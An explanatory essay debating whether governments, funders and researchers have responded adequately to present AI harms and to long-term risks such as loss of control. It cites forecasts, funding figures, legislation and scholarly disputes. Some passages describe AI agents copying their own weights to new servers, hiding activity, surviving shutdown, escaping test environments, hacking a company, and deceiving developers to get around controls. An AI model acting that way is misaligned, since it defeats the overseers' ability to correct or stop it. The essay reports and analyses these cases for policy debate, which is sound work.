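# Has the response to near-term AI risks been adequate, and why are long-term risks harder to manage?

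## Near-term and long-term AI risks, and how to judge a response

Artificial intelligence (AI) came into everyday use after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes text. Later systems also write software, produce convincing pictures and voices, and carry out long tasks on a computer. By the start of 2026 almost a billion people used such systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio at the request of governments. Fraudsters and hackers use the same abilities, and some researchers fear that much stronger systems could escape human control. People disagree about whether governments, companies and researchers have responded adequately to these dangers, partly because of the words they use.

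A near-term risk is a harm that current AI systems or their immediate successors already cause or could cause within a few years. For example, a criminal can use AI to clone a young woman's voice and phone her parents for bail money.

A long-term risk is a harm that depends on AI systems more capable than today's and that may be very large or irreversible. The term describes the kind of risk and doesn't imply when it would occur. For example, a small group with far better AI than anyone else might use it to seize a state without needing the soldiers and officials whose refusal can stop an ordinary coup.

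The most debated long-term risk is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot correct or stop them. For example, an AI agent (a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human intervention) might copy itself to rented servers, hide its activity, and keep running after its developer tried to switch it off. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, three conditions would have to be met for loss of control to occur. First, the system would need the ability to undermine control, including concealment, long-range planning and a way to survive shutdown. Second, it would need a tendency to use that ability, because someone instructed it to or training had given it goals its developers did not intend. Third, people would have to deploy it with enough access to do damage, which an agent with a cloud-computing account has and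 a customer-service bot mostly lacks.

Bengio's panel judged that systems at the time could not do this. In one laboratory study, a model copied to new servers what the researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent a cloud computer. The panel's evidence stops before December 2025, so it does not cover the 2026 incidents in which AI agents got out of their test environments.

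A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public information, complained that the term was "poorly defined to date". Read literally, it covers a chatbot that bypasses one of its own guardrails. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, therefore divides loss of control into three bands by severity: "deviation", which causes harm short of a national emergency; "bounded" loss of control, which is severe and difficult, but not impossible, to contain; and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent.

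### Why the division is crude

The labels "near-term" and "long-term" are convenient but quite imprecise. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, reviewed the definitions then in use and found that the two terms were used to draw four different distinctions.

| What varies | The "near-term" end | The "long-term" end |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | AI systems that exist now | Much more advanced systems |
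| Impacts | Consequences now or very soon | Consequences far in the future |
| Certainty | Problems that people understand fairly well | Speculative problems |
| Extremity | Harm at any scale | Harm on a very large scale |

Each row is a spectrum, and a problem can sit at one end of one row and the opposite end of another. A single definition can also mix rows. In a 2017 guide to careers in AI policy, Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by how advanced the AI would be.

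This causes two practical problems. First, some issues are neglected because they fit neither category. A biased algorithm is present-day technology, but the inequality it feeds could last for generations, and Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that researchers were neglecting this combination of current systems and lasting effects. Second, people misunderstand each other's arguments. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never relied on its being soon. Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how much the problem mattered and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet. Andrew Ng, another computer scientist, expressed doubt that such work was useful yet when he compared worrying about advanced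 AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

Despite this criticism, the distinction is still in use. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026), a study of AI policy in Africa, cites the warning but still divides risks into "proximate" and "structural". Its reason is that a national parliament can act alone on deepfakes, the AI-made recordings and images that pass for real people, but cannot by itself govern the foreign companies that build the most advanced systems. The study adds that the two kinds of risk worsen each other, since disinformation that weakens democratic oversight now makes it easier for power to become concentrated later.

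The two groups of risks also still differ fairly clearly in how certain they are. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a team co-led from Beijing and Cambridge, examines frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time and the agents built on them. It concludes that crime, false information and failures in critical systems have already done tangible harm, while the conditions that could set off a catastrophe remain poorly understood. The labels "near-term" and "long-term" are therefore worth keeping as rough names for the two groups, as long as readers don't take them as predictions of when the harms will occur.

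### How far away is "long-term"?

The labels "near-term" and "long-term" are most outdated on timing. In a 2023 survey discussed in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median AI researcher gave even odds of "high-level machine intelligence", roughly machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, by 2047. Amateur and professional forecasters on the website Metaculus had already moved their expected date for the first general AI from mid-2057 to October 2031 in about a year, as The Decoder reported in *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. A 2026 snapshot of Metaculus puts the date at November 2030, with a range from 2028 to 2036. Because the expected date has hardly shifted since the big drop, it is now years closer.

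The AI Futures Project, a small research group, gives much shorter forecasts. On 10 November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather do its research with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, the one who expected it soonest, had put the chance of it happening before 2029 at 50%. They changed their minds mainly because METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate.

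The group's forecasts warrant some caution, and they have moved in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its predecessor had, and then *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. Less than three months before the November post, even the group's most aggressive model gave a less than 4% chance of the acceleration they now infer. They also say in that post that they want a pause or a marked slowdown.

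A larger panel gave much later dates. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute polled experts for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as affordable AI that beats a strong professional at nearly all desk work. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed. If so, the middle estimate for its arrival was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. Together, these figures imply roughly a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2039, which is substantial when the possible harm is catastrophic. The panel may also have underestimated the current pace of progress. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 AI would manage, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR had measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the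 poll closed.

These forecasts concern different milestones, and nobody has a track record of predicting AGI. Forecasters' answers also change with the wording of the question. Still, the forecasts now range from next year to the middle of the century, and a law can easily take several years to draft and bring into effect. A government that waits for forecasters to agree may run out of time to prepare.

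### Four tests of a response

Judging whether a response was adequate involves at least four questions: did anyone foresee the harm, did action come in time, did someone enforce it, and did it reduce the harm? The answers can differ. The American seat belt is a good illustration because its record is long and nobody has much at stake in it anymore.

The response on seat belts showed good foresight but very poor timeliness. Carmakers were fitting lap belts to all new passenger cars in the United States by 1964 and shoulder belts by 1968, according to NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency. But no state required people to wear them until New York did in 1984, two decades after lap belts became standard. In 1983 only 14% of front-seat occupants wore belts, according to *Seat belts*, from IIHS, a road-safety institute that insurers fund. Regulators and carmakers had earlier tried buzzers and warning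 lights, which raised use to about 28% in some 1973 models.

Stronger enforcement of seat belt laws increased belt use. NHTSA reports in *Seat Belts Save Lives* that use has passed 92% where police may stop a driver simply for not wearing a belt, but reached only 83% where they need another offence first. A lap and shoulder belt cuts a front-seat car occupant's risk of death by about 45%, and the National Safety Council, in *Seat Belts*, gives an estimate of 374,276 lives saved between 1975 and 2017. That total does not count the people who died while legislators hesitated. An observer could fairly have called the policy a failure in 1983 and a triumph in 2017. The belts were much the same, but people were now being made to wear them.

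The fourth test is harder to apply to loss of control over AI than to road safety. Road deaths are frequent and officials record them, so researchers can estimate the effect of a seat-belt law. Nobody can count the losses of control that a safety rule prevented, so any judgment of the response to that risk has to rely mainly on foresight, timeliness and enforcement. Policymakers also face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for strong evidence that may come too late.

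### Why more incidents need not mean failure

Reports of AI-related harm have multiplied, but the count alone can't show whether the response passes the fourth test, because it also depends on how many people use the technology. In December 2024, 30% of American workers used general-purpose AI, and by the middle of the next year 46% did, an increase of about half. If harmful errors at work had risen by 40% over the same months, the rate per user would have fallen. Counts also rise when journalists pay more attention, when a new law requires companies to report, or when a database widens its definition of an incident.

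A falling rate of harm doesn't show that a response is adequate either. In the decades before Congress set the first mandatory federal standards for cars in 1966, road deaths rose sixfold while the number of vehicles rose elevenfold. Deaths per vehicle fell by almost half, but legislators rightly still found the toll intolerable. A useful judgement requires the rate, the severity of the harm, and an estimate of what would have happened without the policy.

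### Policy from the Bletchley summit to December 2026

Timeliness, at least, leaves a paper trail. These are the main dates.

- **1–2 November 2023:** At Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI.
- **21 May 2024:** Sixteen AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at a second summit, in Seoul.
- **1 August 2024:** The EU's AI Act came into force, with most of its duties due to start later.
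- **20 January 2025:** President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order, under which developers of the most powerful models had to share safety test results with the government.
- **11 February 2025:** The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit.
- **19 May 2025:** Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people, AI-made ones included, without their consent.
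- **29 September 2025:** California's governor signed SB 53, a law that obliges large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.
- **11 December 2025:** Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, a move towards pre-emption, in which a federal law or order overrides the laws of the states.
- **February 2026:** India hosted the next summit in the series, in the same month that Bengio's panel published its second report.
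- **2 August 2026:** The European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models that break duties in force since August 2025.
- **November 2026:** The World Internet Conference published an assessment of how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI.

People who agree on every date in that list still disagree about whether the response has been adequate. Some hold that talk of future catastrophe has drawn attention away from people AI already harms. Others think institutions are adapting about as fast as should be expected, or that regulators have already gone too far and are holding back a useful technology. Still others think loss of control is the neglected danger, because a society may get only one chance to prevent it. They disagree about whether concern for one risk comes at the expense of another, and about how to weigh a certain but limited harm against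 an uncertain but enormous one. They also disagree about whether laws written for older technologies can cover AI, and how many years remain to find out.

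## The view that people already harmed have been neglected

In March 2023 more than 2,000 people signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about catastrophic risks, asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Within days, four researchers known for "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They complained that the signatories worried about imaginary "powerful digital minds" and overlooked people AI was already hurting. Their examples included workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering the output of AI systems, artists whose work companies had taken for profit, and immigrants facing "digital border walls". The researchers backed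 some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks on AI-made media, but thought that talk of machine minds let the people who build AI escape blame.

Later versions of the argument are more careful. AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, accepts that long-term risks matter. Its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), objects that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) gets "outsized" attention while powerful systems already in use need rules. *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, similarly recommends that researchers and policymakers with shrinking resources spend most of them on urgent harms and address extinction risks later.

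This view combines three claims: present harms are certain while future ones are speculative, attention is scarce, and companies gain when debate turns to the future. Suppose a hiring algorithm marks down a woman's application because it learned from years of records in which men got the jobs, as Amazon's did. She loses the job whether or not superintelligence ever arrives. A legislator could help her this year, but only by taking time that other people want devoted to extinction risk. The company that sold the algorithm would also much prefer to discuss extinction than its product's effect on her.

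### Certain harms and speculative ones

Present harms are better documented than future ones, and nobody disputes this. Loi and colleagues object to a calculation that some philosophers use to give extinction risk priority anyway. It multiplies the chance of extinction by the number of people who might otherwise have lived in all future generations. Even if the chance is only 1%, the result outweighs any harm that affects only people alive now. Loi and colleagues call this false precision. Anyone can check the odds of a coin toss by tossing the coin, but the 1% comes from polling experts about something that has never happened. The method also leaves out rights, since nobody can put a number on a person's dignity.

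This is a fair criticism of the calculation, but the case for worrying doesn't depend on counting people not yet born. A 1% chance of killing the eight billion people now alive amounts, on average, to 80 million deaths. A sceptic can answer that the true chance is far below 1%, but then has to defend that estimate too. Price (2024) argued in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was responding to the editors of *Nature*, who had dismissed warnings of an AI "doomsday" the year before.

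Brookings relied more on timing. In July 2025 it argued that there was "plenty of time" because companies were not very close to building AI that could threaten people. That judgement is harder to defend now. In 2026 Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety research, wrote in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that many experts now think transformative AI may arrive within a few years. OpenAI's agents have also carried out a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Present harms are still better documented, which is a good reason to act on them but does not justify postponing work on other risks.

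### What frightening headlines do to readers

Researchers have tested the claim that attention is scarce more directly than any other part of the argument. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, each with its opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about the harms AI does now, or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups.

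The February group then rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes. The May group rated the likelihood of those outcomes within ten years and their impact, and the June group rated all three.

The frightening headlines raised belief in AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. Belief in AI's ability to cause immediate harm also rose slightly, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, when it should have fallen if fear of catastrophe crowds out other worries. The 0.12-point rise in June could be chance, though, once the researchers allowed for the number of hypotheses they were testing.

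One result did favour the critics. In May, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after the same correction. In the larger June experiment, their ratings were 0.11 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Overall, the June participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than catastrophe.

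This is decent evidence about what individuals worry about after reading headlines once, but it reveals little about budgets or legislative time. A respondent can rate every risk nine out of ten, whereas a committee that discusses extinction has less time to discuss hiring algorithms. The control group read nothing, so the experiments also didn't test whether editors run stories about extinction in place of stories about biased algorithms, as critics fear.

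### How money and legislative attention were divided

The critics have understated their case on philanthropic money. Loi and colleagues cited $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research. The same organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, committed $351 million to AI safety and security in 2025 alone. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August of that year. The expected 2026 totals in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, add up to about $1.8 billion across the field, although they are rough estimates and may count some money twice.

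Foundations give much less for work on how AI affects people now. Ten of them formed the Humanity AI coalition and pledged $500 million over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. That averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving alone expected to commit in 2026. The coalition has started slowly. Its first round of grants came to a little over $18 million, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, and in September Humanity AI (2026) offered another $10 million for community-led projects.

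The gap doesn't show that AI safety took money from work on present harms. Coefficient Giving also funds global health and farm animal welfare, so money it didn't spend on AI safety might well have gone to a clinic rather than an audit of hiring software. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 review by Grunewald, who found that groups working on AI ethics kept their funding as concern about extinction grew. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The comparison also omits public money. Police forces, courts and equality regulators already deal with fraud and discrimination, while few equivalent bodies deal with loss of control.

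Safety funding could more plausibly hurt other work by drawing away staff. Coefficient Giving is encouraging its grantees to offer higher salaries, and a young researcher who could have audited hiring software may take a better-paid safety job instead. How often that happens is unclear.

Legislative attention was divided quite differently. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 proposed and enacted American federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026. It counted how many mentioned each of 24 risks, and how many of those documents set out specific measures, typically in a paragraph or more.

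| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with specific measures |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 |

Catastrophic risks have plainly not dominated the federal agenda. Privacy, fraud and discrimination all come up far more often than "AI pursuing its own goals", the category closest to loss of control. Adding every document on dangerous capabilities, a category that includes misuse by people, brings the total to at most 161, about the same as fraud alone.

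The table does support part of the complaint. Worse jobs and concentration of power are close to harms that Gebru and colleagues listed in 2023, and federal documents barely cover them. But loss of control is about as neglected, so it is hard to blame their neglect on attention to that risk. Hung and colleagues suggest that these harms are neglected because they raise questions about who should get what, and the people involved rarely agree on the answers.

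The counts are crude. A bill that died counts as much as an executive order in force, and the set mostly excludes general laws, such as those against discrimination. A language model classified the documents, and the MIT researchers who ran the project warn that it tended to mark documents as covering a risk when they only used governance language.

International summits are a better example for the critics. Swoboda and colleagues accept that the British government emphasised existential risk at Bletchley in 2023, though they think this was natural for a meeting about global problems. By the Paris summit of 2025, governments had moved away from that emphasis, a change Brookings welcomed. Loi and colleagues also describe a fellowship through which Open Philanthropy placed an adviser in 2022 with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI.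 This shows that safety funders had access to Congress, but Congress still acted on a present harm in 2025 when it passed the Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate images. Attention is scarce and the imbalance in philanthropy is large, but the evidence that one concern displaced the other is weak.

### Who gains from talk of the future

Loi and colleagues suggest a reason companies might like to discuss extinction. The warnings do them no harm if AI stays controllable, and profits will no longer matter if it doesn't. Either way, a company can look responsible by funding safety research, while fewer people ask about the water its data centres use or how its chatbots manipulate users' emotions. Critics writing in Scientific American in 2023 were harsher, accusing AI laboratories of using the phrase "existential risk" to misdirect regulators and calling the companies' voluntary commitments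 to President Biden "toothless".

Emphasizing future risks would be an odd strategy for AI companies, however. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy companies played down the dangers of their products, and that frightened voters tend to want more regulation. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, partly because it might burden the state's AI companies. Concern about future risks can therefore lead to laws that work against those companies' interests. A year later, Newsom did sign SB 53, which covers safety plans and incident reports.

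Companies can also gain from the opposite argument. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, said that current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Meta donates to Brookings, which discloses this and says donations do not influence its authors. Companies seem to gain from the absence of binding rules, whichever risk people are discussing.

A different conflict of interest has grown since 2023, and it is harder to dismiss. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of safety money, about $40 billion a year, depended on two stock-market listings. The OpenAI Foundation, which the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* expects to give $250 million in 2026, owns a large stake in OpenAI. Researchers who depend on such money may hesitate to recommend rules that would lower the value of the shares. This hesitation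 would weaken work on loss of control as readily as work on present harms.

### Whether anyone has to choose

In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) argue that regulators don't have to choose between addressing AI's current harms and preventing future catastrophes. Their main example is red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. The same tests can expose abusive output and show how easily someone could manipulate the model or get dangerous information out of it. Liability also makes developers more careful about damage of any kind. They expect political benefits too. A senator who cares little about biased hiring may vote for oversight out of fear of catastrophe, and once a law exists, legislators can amend it for new threats instead of starting again.

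Loi and colleagues doubt that such cooperation can last while one side believes that preventing extinction matters more than everything else. The measures also overlap less than the professors imply. Testing might have helped the woman whose application the algorithm marked down, but it does nothing for a traumatised content moderator, an unpaid artist or a town whose water a data centre uses. Those harms come from how companies build and run AI, and labour, copyright and planning law are more likely to provide remedies. Swoboda and colleagues concede that removing bias from training data might do nothing to reduce existential risk.

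Where the measures differ, somebody has to divide the money. Price thinks scarcity is itself a reason to plan for both kinds of risk together, and notes that Sætra and Danaher have made similar points. Ordinary risk management is one way to plan like this. Managers score each hazard by likelihood and severity, then decide whether to accept it, reduce it, insure against it or stop the activity that causes it. A hospital, for example, pays for hand-washing every day and also maintains fire doors that it will probably never need. Staff don't see the fire doors as a distraction from preventing infections, because someone is responsible for deciding how much to spend on each.

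AI risks are difficult to score because leading experts differ enormously on how likely they are, and people who think rights don't belong in a scoring table would object to scoring them at all. Scoring would at least require both camps to say what share of the budget they want. Brookings wanted "the bulk" of time and energy to go to urgent harms, which could leave either 5% or 45% for everything else.

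## The views that institutions are adapting or already over-regulating

The people in that dispute all want governments to do more about AI, but they disagree about where to start. Two other groups doubt that governments need to do much more. One thinks institutions are already adapting to AI, much as they did to cars and electricity. The other thinks fear of AI is producing rules that do more harm than good. The two groups often oppose the same bills, but they rely on different evidence. For example, a year without new AI laws would weaken the first group's case that institutions are adapting, while the second group would welcome it.

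### Barnett and the "inattentive humanity"

In late 2023 Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, criticised "the assumption of an inattentive humanity", his term for the idea, common in stories about AI catastrophe, that the public and governments would do nothing serious until it was too late. The assumption made sense in older stories, where few people would know about the AI. In a 2011 debate Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligence, imagined a small team in a basement whose program learns to rewrite itself and soon overtakes everyone. Nobody would think to regulate such a team. Instead, companies released powerful AI to the public, which drew people's attention to it.

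Barnett's evidence all came from 2023: President Biden's executive order, the Bletchley summit, a statement on extinction risk by leading AI scientists, hearings in Congress, and the letter asking for a pause. AI had done little harm by then, which made the reaction more impressive. Barnett inferred that rules would get stricter as systems grew more capable and people more afraid, so campaigners should worry less about whether regulation came than about whether it was any good. His example of a bad law was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which passed with strong support from both parties. It made breaking a digital lock illegal even when the copying was lawful, and some people think it scared off security researchers.

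Stefan Schubert, another writer on these risks, gave a reason to expect strong reactions to an AI disaster. He was replying to a scenario by Marius Hobbhahn in which an AI-designed virus kills about 1,000 people, another AI hacks a large computer cluster, and the public forgets both as quickly as an oil spill. Schubert argued that people understand oil spills and don't expect many more after one, whereas an AI disaster would come from a technology that few people understand and that gets more powerful every year.

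Part of Hobbhahn's scenario came close to happening in 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The reaction fits Schubert's prediction better than Hobbhahn's. *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), an interview for the French newspaper Libération, says alarm about AI became "the dominant discourse in just a few weeks". A young Anthropic researcher's resignation in September had added to the alarm, though it may not lead to action.

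### What became of Barnett's evidence

Later events in Washington have made Barnett's list less convincing. President Trump revoked the executive order within 15 months, and the later summits paid less attention to catastrophic risk. The pause letter didn't lead to a pause, and Congress didn't pass a law on the safety of frontier AI after the hearings.

The states have done more. In the summer of 2025, the AI Futures Project counted no American laws about catastrophic misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. A few weeks later, California adopted SB 53. The law requires developers to report certain incidents, including when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

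This is fairly close to what Barnett forecast. He gave a 60% to 90% chance that the United States would adopt, before 2035, rules with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. Others had told him that regulators would never manage this. The tests he had in mind included running the model in a simulation, questioning it after altering its weights to make it "drunk", and using a second model as a lie detector. SB 53 requires developers to report dangerous deception once they have found it but doesn't prescribe any test for finding it, so his forecast remains unresolved.

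Its deadline is a problem, though, because a good law in 2034 would prove Barnett right but could come years too late. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. Even their slower forecasts from a year earlier put AI that matches top people at virtually everything between 2030 and 2035. Barnett assumed that AI would improve visibly over years, giving regulators time to study each model's failures. The improvement has been visible, but regulators have less time than he assumed. He also underestimated how easily a new president could undo the previous one's work. On the four tests, his argument does well on foresight and rather poorly on timeliness.

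### AI as an ordinary technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think AI will change society slowly enough that regulators don't need to be quick. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They argue that AI does good or harm mainly when people use it, and that before a laboratory's discovery can affect society, companies have to build products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. Because each step limits how fast this can happen, they expect the largest effects to take decades, even if the discoveries come much faster.

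Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool from the health-software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Failures like this make institutions cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor found that most of about 50 kinds of software for predicting people's behaviour, such as who will commit a crime, still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Generative AI was also used less than headlines suggested. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used it, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

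The economic half of this argument has held up quite well. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts it in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), written when economic growth was still average and unemployment was below 5%. He disagrees with the essay about safety, because AI models acquire dangerous abilities that even their developers did not expect, and criminals can use those models without the board approval a hospital would need.

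Narayanan and Kapoor agree that attackers can move quickly. In response, they propose resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm wherever it comes from. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which means stopping dangerous capabilities from spreading. Take phishing, in which fraudsters pose as a bank by email. To fight it, email providers filter suspicious messages, browsers block known fraudulent sites, and employers train their staff, but nobody restricts who may write an email.

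The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from May 2026, compares AI to fuzzers, programs that bombard software with odd inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have found security flaws faster than any unaided person for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders still gained more than attackers, partly because they have deeper access to their own systems. In the early years, 15-year-olds brought down major shopping websites, but governments did not have to ration the tools.

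AI has no bottleneck like the enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons, which is hard to get, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best private ones. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that a government determined to stop dangerous AI from spreading would have to license each release, then restrict downloadable models, and perhaps eventually control where researchers may travel. This part of the argument is weaker, because a government can require tests before release without ever restricting researchers' travel, and Narayanan and Kapoor regard voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild measure. A few months' warning before downloadable models catch up could also be very useful to a hospital that has to patch its computers.

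Their account of the government's record is a bigger problem for the view that institutions are adapting. Resilience needs Congress to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and schools, hospitals and power companies to improve their defences. It may be good advice, but the federal government has mostly not taken it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan was optimistic about preparedness for catastrophe: "We have work to do but we're on track." In the May 2026 essay, he and Kapoor call policy on resilience "underwhelming" and blame vetoes and procedure that have accumulated in Washington over decades. They had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which almost everyone in the debate supports.

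### The reply from the authors of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly becomes superhuman. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects that they studied the most cautious adopters, when the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. While hospitals deliberated over sepsis software, doctors started using ChatGPT. One study found that 76% of them used it in clinical decisions. Another found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. After an untested update in July 2025, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company took it down briefly, and millions of people then went back to asking it questions.

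These surveys count people and the earlier figures count hours, so both can be right. The second objection is more serious. If AI speeds up AI research, the most important adopters are the AI companies, which are lightly regulated and very good at using their own products. Slow adoption by hospitals would then hardly matter. Ordinary safeguards such as spam filters might not help much either, because they rely partly on the defending software not helping the attacker. The AI Futures Project thinks defending against a hostile superintelligence would be more like counter-espionage, where an agency also has to make sure its own staff are loyal.

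Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, in laws, institutions and the need for real-world experience, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. They think people can control AI without first making it share human goals, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". But they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI learns to improve itself, which gives outsiders something to watch for.

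Some of their predictions can already be checked, including that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction is not yet wrong. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (2026) reported a statistical tie on Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 in spring 2025. The persuasion prediction looks worse. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donating costs people money, though it isn't quite acting against their own interests.

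The two camps have since set out many points of agreement in a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in the magazine *Asterisk* in November 2025. Both want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models, and governments to hire people who understand the technology. Both think AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They also agree that AI would stop being a normal technology if, within a decade, companies built and deployed systems that match the best people at virtually everything.

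The statement also shows how quickly even careful expectations can become outdated. Both the people who expected slow change and those who expected fast change thought that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. But in September 2026, Live Science reported that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow in 88 hours. Mathematics is easier to automate than laboratory work because it doesn't require physical experiments or patients, but both camps were still too conservative about this.

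### The case that governments have gone too far

The Trump administration emphasises the benefits of AI. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The administration also sees AI as a contest with China, in which rules that slow American companies help their Chinese rivals. Its July 2025 AI plan was titled *Winning the Race*. Dean Ball, the plan's lead writer, holds a more careful version of this view. He takes seriously the possibility that superintelligence will arrive soon, but thinks most proposals to govern it are premature and could lock in bad rules. He prefers layers of technical defence and private oversight.

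The administration's main target has been state law. It argues that 50 sets of rules would be hard for any company to follow and hardest for small ones. In its December 2025 order, it told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. It singled out a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms, which it said might force models to give false answers. It wanted Congress to pre-empt state AI laws, but not those on child safety.

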